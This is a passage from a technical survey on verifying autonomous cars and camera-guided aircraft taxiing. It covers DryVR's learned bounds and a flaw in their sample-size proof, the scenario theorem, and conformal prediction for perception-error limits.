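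If the tester can show that no situation is more than c times as likely in reality as in the simulator, and the simulator correctly determines which situations end in a crash, then the real crash probability is at most c times the simulated one. But c can be large because small errors compound. If the real probability of a driver's action is 10% higher than the modelled one in every second, a particular minute of driving could be 1.1^60, or about 300, times as likely in reality as in the simulator.

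Researchers have measured parts of the simulation gap by repeating simulated tests with real cars. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues simulated encounters between a car and a pedestrian, then ran a small selection of them on a track with a real car and a dummy. Roughly six in ten of the tests that were unsafe in the simulator were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine in ten of those that were safe in the simulator were also safe on the track. The tests that were safe in the simulator but unsafe on the track matter most, because a tester who relied on the simulator would have missed them.

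Other researchers compare the statistics of simulated and recorded traffic. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan, Zou and colleagues trained a traffic model on recordings from a roundabout. They then checked whether it reproduced the speeds, near misses, crash rate and types of crash observed there. This tests the assumed distribution directly, but only for one place and for events common enough to appear in the recordings.

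A fleet's record can serve as a further check, and Waymo uses its crash statistics to test whether its assessments before release were sound. A large fleet can check a predicted injury rate within months, but checking a predicted death rate takes much longer. If a simulator predicts one death per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the real rate is no higher.

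## Overtaking and lane merging: known switching logic, unknown vehicle dynamics

Engineers usually know part of a driverless car well, although test miles and random simulations treat the whole car as a black box. The code that decides when to change lanes or brake may be short and readable, while the car's motion depends on hundreds of physical parameters that nobody can turn into usable equations. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool for such partly known systems, or gray boxes. The tool needs a graph of the driving modes and a simulator that can run the car within any one mode. It then tries to prove that no run ends in a collision, for every starting position and switching time within stated ranges. The proof uses a bound that DryVR estimates from simulated runs, so the proof is only as reliable as that estimate.

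### A graph of modes and a simulator

In the overtaking test, car A starts behind car B in the same lane, pulls out, passes and moves back in. Each car is always in one of a few modes: cruising, speeding up, braking gently, braking hard, or changing to the left or right lane. A graph shows which mode can follow which, and each arrow in it carries a time interval. An arrow from "cruise" to "change left" with the interval [5, 10] means the car can switch at any time between 5 and 10 seconds after it began cruising. The graph has no loops, so every run makes a limited number of switches in a limited time. The cars collide if they are less than 2 units apart both along the road and across it.

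The simulator takes a mode, a starting state and a list of times, and returns the state at each time. Fan and colleagues assume that the mode and starting state determine the motion, and that the simulator calculates this motion exactly. They used a vehicle model from the software company MathWorks, so the gap between simulation and real vehicles remains. The graph must also include every switch the real controller can make. A proof for switching times of 5 to 10 seconds does not cover a switch after 11 seconds.

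DryVR represents every abrupt change as an arrow in the graph, so each mode is free of the changes that made a Lipschitz constant hard to justify for aircraft collision avoidance. Within a mode, two cars that start close together and accelerate in the same way should stay fairly close.

### How far nearby runs drift apart

A *discrepancy function* puts a number on "fairly close". It gives an upper limit on the distance between any two runs in the same mode, and this limit shrinks to zero as their starting states approach each other. DryVR uses the form

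distance at time t ≤ |x₁ − x₂| · K · e^(γt),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two starting states and K and γ are constants for the mode.

Engineers who have the equations of motion can always use K = 1 and set γ to the equations' Lipschitz constant L. Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, warn that this bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. With L = 2, it allows the distance between two runs to grow 22,000-fold in five seconds. Real cars in the same mode drift apart much more slowly, so DryVR estimates K and γ from simulated runs.

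Dividing both sides by the starting distance and taking logarithms gives

ln(distance at time t / distance at the start) ≤ γt + ln K.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t. Each pair of simulated runs supplies one point for each recorded time, and DryVR finds a line on or above all the points by solving a linear program, which computers do quickly. A high line would make the later steps too conservative, so the program minimises γT + ln K, the height of the line at the final time T.

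Suppose two runs start 1 metre apart and are 1.2, 1.5 and 2 metres apart after one, two and three seconds. The logarithms of these distances are 0.18, 0.41 and 0.69, and the logarithm of the starting distance is 0. The line must reach a height of 0.69 at three seconds. Several lines do so without falling below the other points, and the one with the smallest K has K = 1 and γ = 0.231. Under this bound, any two runs in this mode are at most twice as far apart after three seconds as at the start.

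A single exponential may fit poorly over a long period, so DryVR can also divide the time into intervals, each with its own γ. It chooses the intervals so that γ stays below 2. In the published tests, this gave tighter results for an engine controller but made little difference for the other systems.

### From a few runs to all of them

Given K and γ, we can use one simulated run to bound all the runs that start near it. Suppose car A starts within 0.5 metres of the simulated starting point, and car B's position is known exactly. After three seconds, the bound puts A within 0.5 × 2 = 1 metre of its simulated position. If the simulated gap to B is then 2.8 metres, the true gap is at least 1.8 metres. This lower bound is less than the required 2 metres, so the result is inconclusive.

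DryVR then refines the estimate by splitting the starting range in half and simulating a run from the middle of each half. Suppose the gaps in these two runs after three seconds are 2.6 and 3.0 metres. Each run represents starts within 0.25 metres of its own, so the uncertainty at that time is 0.5 metres. The true gap is therefore at least 2.1 metres in one half and 2.5 in the other, so both halves are safe at that moment. Repeating this for every time step produces a tube around each simulated run, and together the tubes over-approximate the reachable set.

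DryVR also uses each tube to find the starting states for the next mode. If A can start changing lanes between 5 and 10 seconds after it began cruising, every state in the cruising tube between those times is a possible starting state for the lane change. DryVR fits a new bound for the lane change from that set, builds a new tube and continues along the graph. One pass covers every possible switching time, including combinations that random simulation would probably miss. The sets tend to grow from one mode to the next, so a refinement can also split a switching interval into shorter ones.

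If no tube touches the unsafe states, DryVR reports "safe". If part of a tube lies entirely inside the unsafe states, every run in that part leads to a collision, so DryVR reports "unsafe" and gives the path that led there. Otherwise, it refines again.

### The verdicts

Fan and colleagues ran the tests on a laptop. Positions are in the simulator's units of length along the road.

| Manoeuvre | Where the other cars start | Verdict | Refinements | Run time |
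|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | B at 14 to 16 | Safe | 4 | 208 s |
| Overtaking | B at 4 to 6.5 | Unsafe | 5 | 153 s |
| Merging | B at −2 to 2 | Safe | 0 | 55 s |
| Merging | B at 2 to 10 | Unsafe | – | 39 s |
| Overtaking with a third car ahead | B at 14 to 23, C at 36 to 45 | Safe | 4 | 198 s |
| Overtaking with a third car ahead | B at 14 to 15, C at 16 to 20 | Unsafe | – | 21 s |

DryVR tries some random runs before the full analysis and stops if one of them ends in a collision. This probably explains why two of the unsafe cases show no refinements.

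A larger starting gap can make the manoeuvre less safe. In a simplified version where B cruises throughout, overtaking was safe when B started at 15 to 17 and unsafe when it started at 30 to 40. Car A changes lanes on a timetable, so in the unsafe cases it probably moved back into the lane before it had passed B.

The researchers also tested the learned bounds for dozens of modes. They fitted each bound to a small set of training runs, then checked it on 1,000 new runs by comparing every pair of runs at every recorded time. The bounds held at 96% of the points with more than 10 training runs and at over 99.9% with more than 20.

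### Reusing a verdict for another graph

Controllers change often, and repeating the whole analysis after each change takes a lot of work. If a new graph has the same modes and starting states as an old one, and every sequence of switches it allows is also possible in the old one, then the new system can reach only states that the old one could, so a "safe" verdict for the old graph also holds for the new one.

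In an example from Fan and colleagues, a car brakes for an obstacle. Two sensors can trigger the brakes, one after 1 to 2 seconds and the other after 2.5 to 3.5. DryVR checks a simpler graph with a single arrow, on which braking can start at any time from 0.5 to 4.5 seconds. That interval contains both of the others, so if the simple graph is safe, so is the real one. A program can confirm this kind of match by pairing the vertices of the two graphs and checking that the simple graph's intervals contain the real graph's. This takes polynomial time and requires no simulation.

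The same idea can extend a proof to runs of unlimited length. If a car goes through a sequence of modes and always finishes in a state from which the sequence was already allowed to start, repeating the sequence cannot reach any new states. Fan and colleagues applied this to an engine that alternates between normal and high-power running. DryVR estimated the ratio of air to fuel at 14.68 to 14.71 before a round of the two modes and 14.69 to 14.70 after it. The other variables also stayed within their starting ranges, so checking one round was enough for any number of rounds.

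### A flaw in the sample-size proof

All these verdicts assume that the learned bounds are correct. Fan and colleagues support this with a short proof. If a line fails for more than a share ε of all points, then k independent sample points miss all the failures with probability at most (1 − ε)^k. They conclude that

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

samples are enough to find, with confidence 1 − δ, a line that fails for less than a share ε of the points. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives 691.

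This is almost the zero-failure formula for clean runs, which is valid when the inspector chooses the robot before testing it. DryVR chooses a line that fits the samples after seeing them. Suppose the program can pick from ten tight bounds, each of which fails on a different 1% of the points, and one loose bound that never fails. It picks a tight bound whenever one holds on every sample. Each tight bound has about a 0.1% chance of holding on all 691 samples, so the chance that at least one does is about 1%. The program therefore picks a bad bound about ten times as often as the formula implies. DryVR chooses from infinitely many lines, so adding up the chances for each line does not work.

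The *scenario theorem*, which Campi and Garatti published in 2008, solves this problem. Suppose a program chooses d parameters to minimise a linear cost, subject to one constraint from each of N independent samples. The constraints must be convex. Here this means that if two lines both lie above a sample's points, so does any line that averages the two. There must also be a solution, and a fixed rule for choosing between equally good ones. Then the probability that the chosen parameters violate the constraint of a new sample more than a share ε of the time is at most

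Σ_{i=0..d−1} C(N,i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i).

This is the chance of seeing fewer than d violations in N runs of a system with violation probability ε. The reason is that at most d samples hold the solution in place. The best line rests on at most two samples, and removing any of the others would leave it where it is, so those others act as a test of the line. With one fitted parameter, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the zero-failure formula. With two, K and γ, the requirement becomes

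(1 − ε)^N + N · ε · (1 − ε)^(N−1) ≤ δ.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this first holds at N = 920. With only 691 samples, the theorem limits the chance of a bad line to about 0.0077, nearly eight times the stated 0.001.

Fan and colleagues attribute their result to a more general theory of learning, which does cover bounds chosen after seeing the data but usually requires more samples. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a formula of this kind to check barrier certificates fitted to data:

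N ≥ (5/ε) · (ln(4/δ) + v · ln(40/ε)).

Here v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of candidate functions is. v is 2 for points above or below a line, and the formula gives about 12,400 samples. Unlike the scenario theorem, this approach does not need convex constraints.

The conference version of the DryVR paper and a 2019 book chapter by Fan and Mitra both repeat the original proof. The chapter also warns that the learned bound may be wrong for some pairs of runs, but says experiments suggest this almost never happens.

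The error in the formula is easy to correct, and 920 samples take little more effort to collect than 691. The definition of a sample matters much more.

### What counts as one sample

Twenty simulated runs form 190 pairs. With 100 to 10,000 recorded times per run, DryVR has between 19,000 and 1.9 million points to fit, but these provide less information than the same number of independent points would. If two runs are unusually far apart after 3.0 seconds, they will still be after 3.1. The pairs are not independent either, because each run belongs to 19 of them.

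The scenario theorem applies if each sample is an entire pair of runs that shares no run with any other pair. Each sample then requires the line to lie above all of that pair's points. Each pair uses two runs, so 920 samples require 1,840 runs for each mode. Twenty runs give only ten samples, enough to guarantee with 95% confidence only that the bound fails for at most 39% of new pairs. In *Road to safe autonomy*, Fan and colleagues apply the same formula to the number of starting states. This is closer to counting independent draws, but it does not correct for choosing the bound afterwards. Also, a bound on the distance between two runs holds or fails for pairs rather than for single starting states.

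The best evidence for the small training sets is therefore the test on 1,000 new runs. This test needs no scenario theorem, because the bound is fixed before the new runs begin. The 1,000 runs make 500 independent pairs. If no pair had broken the bound at any time, the zero-failure formula would have shown, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.6% of pairs break it.

Fan and colleagues reported the share of points instead, which is harder to interpret. Each run is in 0.2% of the pairs. If the bound failed at half the recorded times in every pair that included one particular run, it would still hold at 99.9% of the points. A score of 99.9% could therefore mean either that tiny violations are scattered everywhere or that the car behaves differently from one starting state, which would matter much more for safety.

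An analyst can fit the bound to any number of runs, fix it, and then test it on 688 new independent pairs. If no pair violates the bound, the analyst can claim ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. If a few do, the analyst can still claim a larger ε. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) takes this approach with reachable sets learned by a neural network, allowing some violations in the samples but giving a weaker guarantee as a result.

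### From most pairs to all pairs

Even if ε is correct, a "safe" verdict may be wrong. The theorem that guarantees the verdict assumes that the bounds hold for every pair of runs, but learning can establish only that they hold for most pairs. A run that causes a collision may belong to one of the pairs that violate the bounds.

It is also hard to turn ε into a probability of collision. ε describes pairs of runs drawn at random, but DryVR builds its tubes around particular simulated runs. A bound that fails for 1% of random pairs could fail for a much larger share of the pairs that include one of those runs. For later modes, DryVR samples from an over-approximated set of starting states, and real cars may enter the mode mostly in a small part of that set. The overtaking graph has 12 vertices, each with its own bound. With δ = 0.001 for each, the chance that at least one bound is bad can reach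 1.2% in a single pass, and every refinement raises it further by requiring new fits.

A missed run can also be far outside the tube. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, point out that a guarantee about probability permits an estimate to leave out a thin region far from everything it includes. They ask how many samples would be needed to place every reachable state within a distance r of the estimate. For a system with n state variables, a time limit T and equations with Lipschitz constant L, the number grows roughly as

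(e^(LT) / r)^n.

Liu and colleagues prove that no method of estimating the set from independent samples can do fundamentally better in the worst case. If LT = 1, r is a tenth of the size of the starting set, and the required confidence is 95%, their lower bound is about 39,000 samples for four state variables, which can describe one car's position and velocity. For the eight variables needed to describe two cars, it is about 1.3 billion.

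An analyst who wants only a bound on the violation probability does not need DryVR. Simulating 688 complete manoeuvres without a collision, with random starting positions and switching times, gives ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 without K or γ. DryVR is worth the extra work when engineers have good reason to think that a bound fitted to some runs holds for all of them, for example because the motion within a mode is smooth and the fitted constants stay the same as they add more runs. The verdict then covers every start and every switching time, including switching times to which nobody can assign a probability. It is a proof under the assumption that the fitted bound holds for all runs, and the 99.9% score is evidence for that assumption.

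### Learning the motion with a Gaussian process

Other methods estimate the motion itself instead of how fast runs drift apart. Gaussian-process regression predicts an unknown function from noisy measurements and reports how uncertain each prediction is. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, use it to learn where a system will be one step later. If μ(x) is the prediction from state x, σ(x) its reported uncertainty and f(x) the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

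|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ c · σ(x) for every x at once.

The researchers divide the state space into cells and use this error bound to calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving from each cell to every other. A model checker then sorts the starting cells into those that certainly meet the specification, those that certainly do not, and those that are undecided. A "certain" result depends on the error bound being correct, and the factor c depends on B, an upper bound on the unknown function's norm, which limits how sharply the function can vary.

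Jackson and colleagues note that others often choose B by rule of thumb, and they offer a formula for it: the function's largest absolute value, divided by the square root of the smallest similarity κ that the method assigns to any two points. The formula is wrong. Take two points a and b with similarity 0.9, and the function

f(x) = 10 · (κ(a,x) − κ(b,x)).

With the usual choice of κ, f falls steadily from 1 at a to −1 at b. The formula gives an upper bound of 1/√0.9, or about 1.05, on its norm, but the true norm is √20, or about 4.5. Error margins based on the formula could therefore be far too narrow. B, like the Lipschitz constant in the delivery robot's grid of test speeds, has to come from knowledge of the system.

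### Widening a model until it fits the data

Engineers who have a rough model can add uncertainty to it until it accounts for everything they have measured. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes a systematic way to do this. The analyst states which quantities are uncertain, such as the starting state or a disturbance at each step. A linear program then finds the smallest ranges for which every measurement lies inside the model's reachable set. If some model parameters are also unknown, the program searches for those too. If there is no model at all, a genetic algorithm tries candidate equations, keeping and recombining the better ones. The paper applies the approach to measurements from a real vehicle, which avoids the simulation gap.

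The analyst can then verify the widened model with ordinary reachability analysis. This assumes that the system will never do anything outside the measured ranges. Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that a finite number of samples can't prove this. For example, recordings made only on dry floors would not widen the delivery robot's model enough to cover wet floors.

The scenario theorem can bound the remaining risk when the fit is a linear program and the test runs are independent. With ten adjustable ranges, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, it requires about 2,260 runs. Searching for unknown parameters or equations is generally not a convex problem, so an analyst who does so should test the finished model on new runs.

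### Learning the switching logic by asking questions

DryVR takes the graph of modes as given. If a supplier keeps the controller's code secret, engineers may have to work out the switching logic from outside. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed how to do this for a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as inputs arrive.

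Suppose a controller receives the report "free" or "blocked" every second and changes lanes after two "free" reports in a row. The learning program resets it, sends a sequence of reports and records what happens. A "free" report triggers a lane change if it follows another "free" but not if it comes right after a reset, so the controller must be in a different state after one "free" than after a reset. In every experiment so far, the controller has behaved the same after "blocked" as after a reset, so the program treats those two as the same state. When it has sorted all its histories this way, it proposes an automaton with three states: no free report yet, one free report, and changing lanes.

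Angluin's method then needs someone to say whether the proposal is right and, if it is wrong, to supply a sequence on which it fails. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. For a black box, nobody can answer this kind of question, so testing has to take its place. Angluin gives a sample size for random tests. To accept the i-th proposal, the program needs

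(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

new random sequences, all of which must match. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 761 sequences for the first proposal and 1,038 for the fifth. The extra term keeps the total chance of accepting a bad proposal below δ, however many proposals there are. Because every proposal faces new samples, the method avoids the flaw in DryVR's proof.

*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) combined learning with model checking. A model checker examines each proposed automaton for violations of the specification. If it finds one, the program tries the same inputs on the real system. If the system also fails, the counterexample is genuine; if it behaves differently, the automaton is wrong, and the result helps to correct it. If the model checker finds no violation, the program compares the automaton with the real system by systematic testing.

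That comparison can end in a proof, without ε or δ, if the engineers know an upper limit on the number of states and can reliably reset the system. Suppose the controller also changes lanes after 50 "blocked" reports in a row, whether or not there is a gap. To count those reports, it needs about 50 more states than the learning program has found. If the engineers assume that three states are enough, they will accept the wrong automaton and may prove it safe, but if they allow for 50 extra states, they have to test every sequence of 50 further reports, about 10^15 in all.

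## Camera-guided aircraft taxiing: measured perception errors and known motion

Boeing is developing an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and returns two numbers. The *cross-track error* is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the *heading error* is the angle between its direction and the centreline. A controller turns these numbers into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that TaxiNet cannot determine where on the airport the aircraft is, only where it is relative to the centreline.

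In camera-guided taxiing, engineers know both the controller and the aircraft's motion and can describe them in a few lines of arithmetic, whereas DryVR's users knew a car's switching logic but not its motion. The unknown part is perception, because nobody has a formula for the picture a camera will take from a given position. Light, weather and skid marks all change it. Researchers have therefore kept the equations and replaced the camera with something they can analyse: an image generator, a table of error rates, or a limit on the size of the error.

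### An image generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a network that does the same job as TaxiNet but is much smaller. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) The network steers a Cessna down a runway at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator, using greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the right wing. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original colour images measured 200 by 360 pixels, so shrinking them and removing the colour cut the input from 216,000 numbers to 128.

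Even 128 inputs are too many to divide into cells, and nobody can define the set of all images that look like a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The training data were 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers that account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Verification tools could not handle the generator's design, so the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate it. They then connected the simpler network's output to the input of the steering network, creating a combined network with four inputs.

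The rest of the system is simple. If p and θ are the network's estimates of position and heading, the steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

At 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and back wheels, the true position and heading change over a time step Δt as follows:

new p = p + 5 · Δt · sin θ

new θ = θ + Δt · tan φ.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verification program found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could produce. Suppose a cell covers positions from 3.00 to 3.17 metres from the centreline and headings from 4.00 to 4.47 degrees. After a one-second time step, the aircraft will be between 3.35 and 3.56 metres from the centreline. If the images allow any steering angle from −5 to −3 degrees, its new heading will be between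 −1.0 and 1.5 degrees. Every cell that overlaps these ranges is a possible successor. The program marks the cells off the runway as unsafe, then repeatedly marks every cell with an unsafe successor until there are no more to mark. The aircraft is certain to stay on the runway if it starts in an unmarked cell.

The unmarked cells covered the whole width of the runway for reasonably small heading errors. The marked cells on the runway were those where the aircraft was near an edge and pointing outwards. A second calculation showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. This calculation allows any generated image at every step, so the result holds even if the worst one appears every time.

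The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To find out how much it misses, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, where a distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black. This helped them identify a poor generator that had left out large parts of the centreline. But even a good generator rarely reproduces a genuine image exactly, and the proof does not cover images that are only close to generated ones. To include them, an analyst would also have to prove that small changes to an image have little effect on the steering, which the researchers left for future work. They also measured the distances on the training images, so the results provide little evidence about other weather or times of day.

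The generator's two extra numbers have no physical meaning, so a reader cannot tell which conditions their range covers. Katz and colleagues narrowed that range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] because the generator produced flawed images near the limits. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, instead trained a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting. On aircraft taxiing and emergency braking, it reproduced unseen images more accurately than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. Akinwande and colleagues ran their verification method only on emergency braking. The method reached a verdict for more than 80% of the starting conditions in the colour-image version, for which nobody had previously reported verification results.

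### A table of error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed Boeing's own TaxiNet, at full image size. They did not model images at all. They sorted positions into five bands and headings into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it confused one category with another. The results for heading were:

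| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network. Combined with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion, they form a Markov chain that a model checker can analyse in a fraction of a second, however large the network is.

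When the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, the network reads the position correctly 84.2% of the time and the heading 67.5% of the time. The model treats the two errors as independent, so both readings are correct with probability 0.842 × 0.675, or about 57%. In another 4.5% of cases, the network places the aircraft too far right and heading left, and the two errors cancel. The controller therefore steers straight about 61% of the time, right 27% and left 12%. Turning right is the more dangerous mistake because the network often fails to detect a rightward heading.

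The specification requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. Over 29 moves, the published probabilities give about a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 25% chance of turning too far. A check that discards suspicious images and takes new ones reduces these figures to about 14% and 13%. The figures do not reliably show how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway, because the model is so coarse that a single wrong turn moves the aircraft into the next band. They are more useful for comparing versions of the system and for finding the errors that matter most.

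The error rates are estimates. The network did not place the aircraft on the right in any of the 398 images taken from the far left of the taxiway. By the zero-failure bound, the true rate of this mistake could still be as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence, even if the images are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but the program could handle at most three moves within two hours, and only after they left out every mistake that did not appear in the data.

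The Markov chain also samples the perception error independently at each step, although consecutive images look much alike. Suppose one image in ten misleads the network and three misleading images in a row send the aircraft off the taxiway. The chance that three given images all mislead the network is 0.001 if the errors are independent but 0.1 if glare affects either all three or none, even though the table of error rates is the same in both cases.

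Lighting has exactly this kind of lasting effect. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A table that mixed the two equally would give an accuracy of about 73%, which is wrong both by day and by night. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table and Markov chain for each condition. If P_bright and P_dark are the matrices of transition probabilities and x is the starting distribution, the distribution after 20 bright steps and 10 dark ones is

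x · P_bright^20 · P_dark^10.

They also give a rule that bounds the chance of an error when the conditions can follow one another in any order. The rule requires a table for every condition, so it does not cover fog if nobody has collected images in fog.

### A limit on the error

A reachability program needs only a limit on the size of the error, not the probability of every error. *Conformal prediction* computes such a limit from recorded runs without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution.

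Suppose engineers record the largest position error in each of 99 runs of the finished system and want a limit for the next run. If nothing distinguishes that run from the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are ranked. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which happens exactly when it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. If that recorded error is 1.4 metres, the engineers can say with 95% probability that the position error will not exceed 1.4 metres at any point in the next run.

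For N recorded runs and a permitted failure probability α, the limit is the recorded error in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest and rounding up. If k is greater than N, there is no finite limit, so the engineers need at least 1/α − 1 runs. For α = 0.05, that is 19. The usual version is called *split* conformal prediction because it splits the data. Engineers train the network on one part and calculate the limit from the other, since a network tends to make smaller errors on the images it learned from.

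The 95% is an average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have recorded. With 99 runs, there is about a 45% chance that the error will exceed their particular limit in more than 5% of future runs. The 95% average is therefore a weaker claim than ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the engineers use the largest recorded error as the limit, the stronger claim requires 59 runs, while the weaker one requires 19.

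### Covering every step of a run

A single error limit for the whole run is overly conservative when errors are large only briefly. If the camera is off by 1.4 metres for one second in a patch of glare, the reachability program has to allow a 1.4-metre error at every step, which enlarges the reachable set.

The engineers could calculate a separate limit for each time step. The chance that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the chances for each, a rule known as the *union bound*. To keep the total at 5% over 50 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.05/50 = 0.001. This takes

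1/0.001 − 1 = 999 runs,

and with exactly 999, the limit at each step is the largest error that any of them had at that step. The engineers therefore need about fifty times as many runs as for a single limit, and one unusual run can determine the result.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues set a limit on perception error for each region of possible states instead of each time step. They record the largest error in each region on each run, then divide the allowed 5% chance of exceeding a limit among the regions. Seven regions with equal shares require only 139 runs, however many steps a run has. A search program uses one set of runs to choose the regions and can also give them unequal shares. Using a separate set to calculate the limits avoids the flaw in DryVR's sample-size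 proof.

The reachability program then assumes the worst error within the limit at every step. If the real errors stay within their limits throughout a run, the system stays inside the calculated sets. The system therefore has at least a 95% probability of staying inside them for the entire run.

The researchers did not test the method on TaxiNet. One test system was Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, using a camera to find its position. The other was a model of a racing car at one-tenth scale that turns a corner using laser distance measurements. In both cases, they compared their limits with an existing method that sets and optimises limits by time step. The table gives the version of each method with the smallest reachable sets:

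| Test system | Limits set by | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 90 steps | 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, 90 steps | Time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 50 steps | 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, 50 steps | Time step | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, limits by region reduced the total size by about a fifth, but the analysis took five times as long because a reachable set that crosses a boundary splits into cases. For the racing car, the total size hardly changed, but the guaranteed distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres.

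### Why a closed loop can break the guarantee

Conformal prediction requires the recorded runs and the new run to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable, but the steps within a run are not, because each steering command affects where the aircraft takes the next picture. Geng and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as one sample.

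Whole runs also stop being exchangeable if the controller changes. Suppose the engineers collect images while a human pilot taxis close to the centreline, calculate a limit, and then let the network steer. A small error moves the aircraft sideways to where the pilot rarely went and where the next error is likely to be larger. In the test data of Păsăreanu and colleagues, TaxiNet identified the correct position band 84% of the time near the centreline but only 25% of the time at the far left. The limit can therefore fail even if the camera, network and weather stay the same.

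An earlier version of the method, in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), therefore requires recorded runs from the controller being verified. Waite, Geng and colleagues leave the use of other runs for future work. Engineers who adjust the steering after a failed verification have to collect new runs, as they would if they were counting clean runs.

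Geng and colleagues say their Mountain Car test covers a shift in conditions, because the network had trained on sharp images and they blurred the images in the test. However, they blurred the images in both the calibration and test runs. The test therefore shows that the method can give valid limits for a network that performs badly, but not that the limits stay valid if conditions change after calibration.

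### Allowing for a change in conditions

Several extensions of conformal prediction allow the new conditions to differ from the old ones, but each replaces exchangeability with another assumption.

*Weighting* works when only the mix of conditions changes and the engineers know the new mix. Suppose 80 of 100 recorded runs took place in bright light and 20 in the dark, but the aircraft will now taxi in the dark half the time. Each dark run then counts as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 runs, and each bright one as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Without weights, a 95% limit can leave the four largest errors above it. With weights, the limit can leave only one error above it if the largest errors all come from dark runs. The method assumes that errors in the dark have the same distribution as before. It also cannot correct for fog if none of the recorded runs were foggy.

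Engineers who do not know what will change can instead assume a maximum size for the change. If no event's probability rises by more than d under the new conditions, a limit that fails with probability α under the old ones fails with probability at most α + d. If d = 0.04, keeping α + d at 5% requires α = 0.01, and therefore at least 99 runs. But d is hard to justify for whole runs. If the probabilities at each step can change by 0.01, those for a 50-step run can change by as much as 1 − 0.99^50, or almost 0.4, and no choice of α can then keep the total at 5%.

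*Adaptive* methods adjust the limit during operation, raising it after each failure and lowering it slightly after each success. They can keep the long-run failure rate near 5% without any assumption about how conditions change. But they require the true position soon after each estimate, and they give no guarantee for any particular run, so an aircraft could leave the taxiway during one of the permitted failures.

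### Measuring whether the old proof still applies

Engineers who can collect data in the new environment can check whether that environment still fits their model. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a table of error rates, like the one for TaxiNet, but replaces each rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval. For example, TaxiNet misread a rightward heading as leftward in 211 of 1,972 images, which gives an interval of roughly 9% to 12%.

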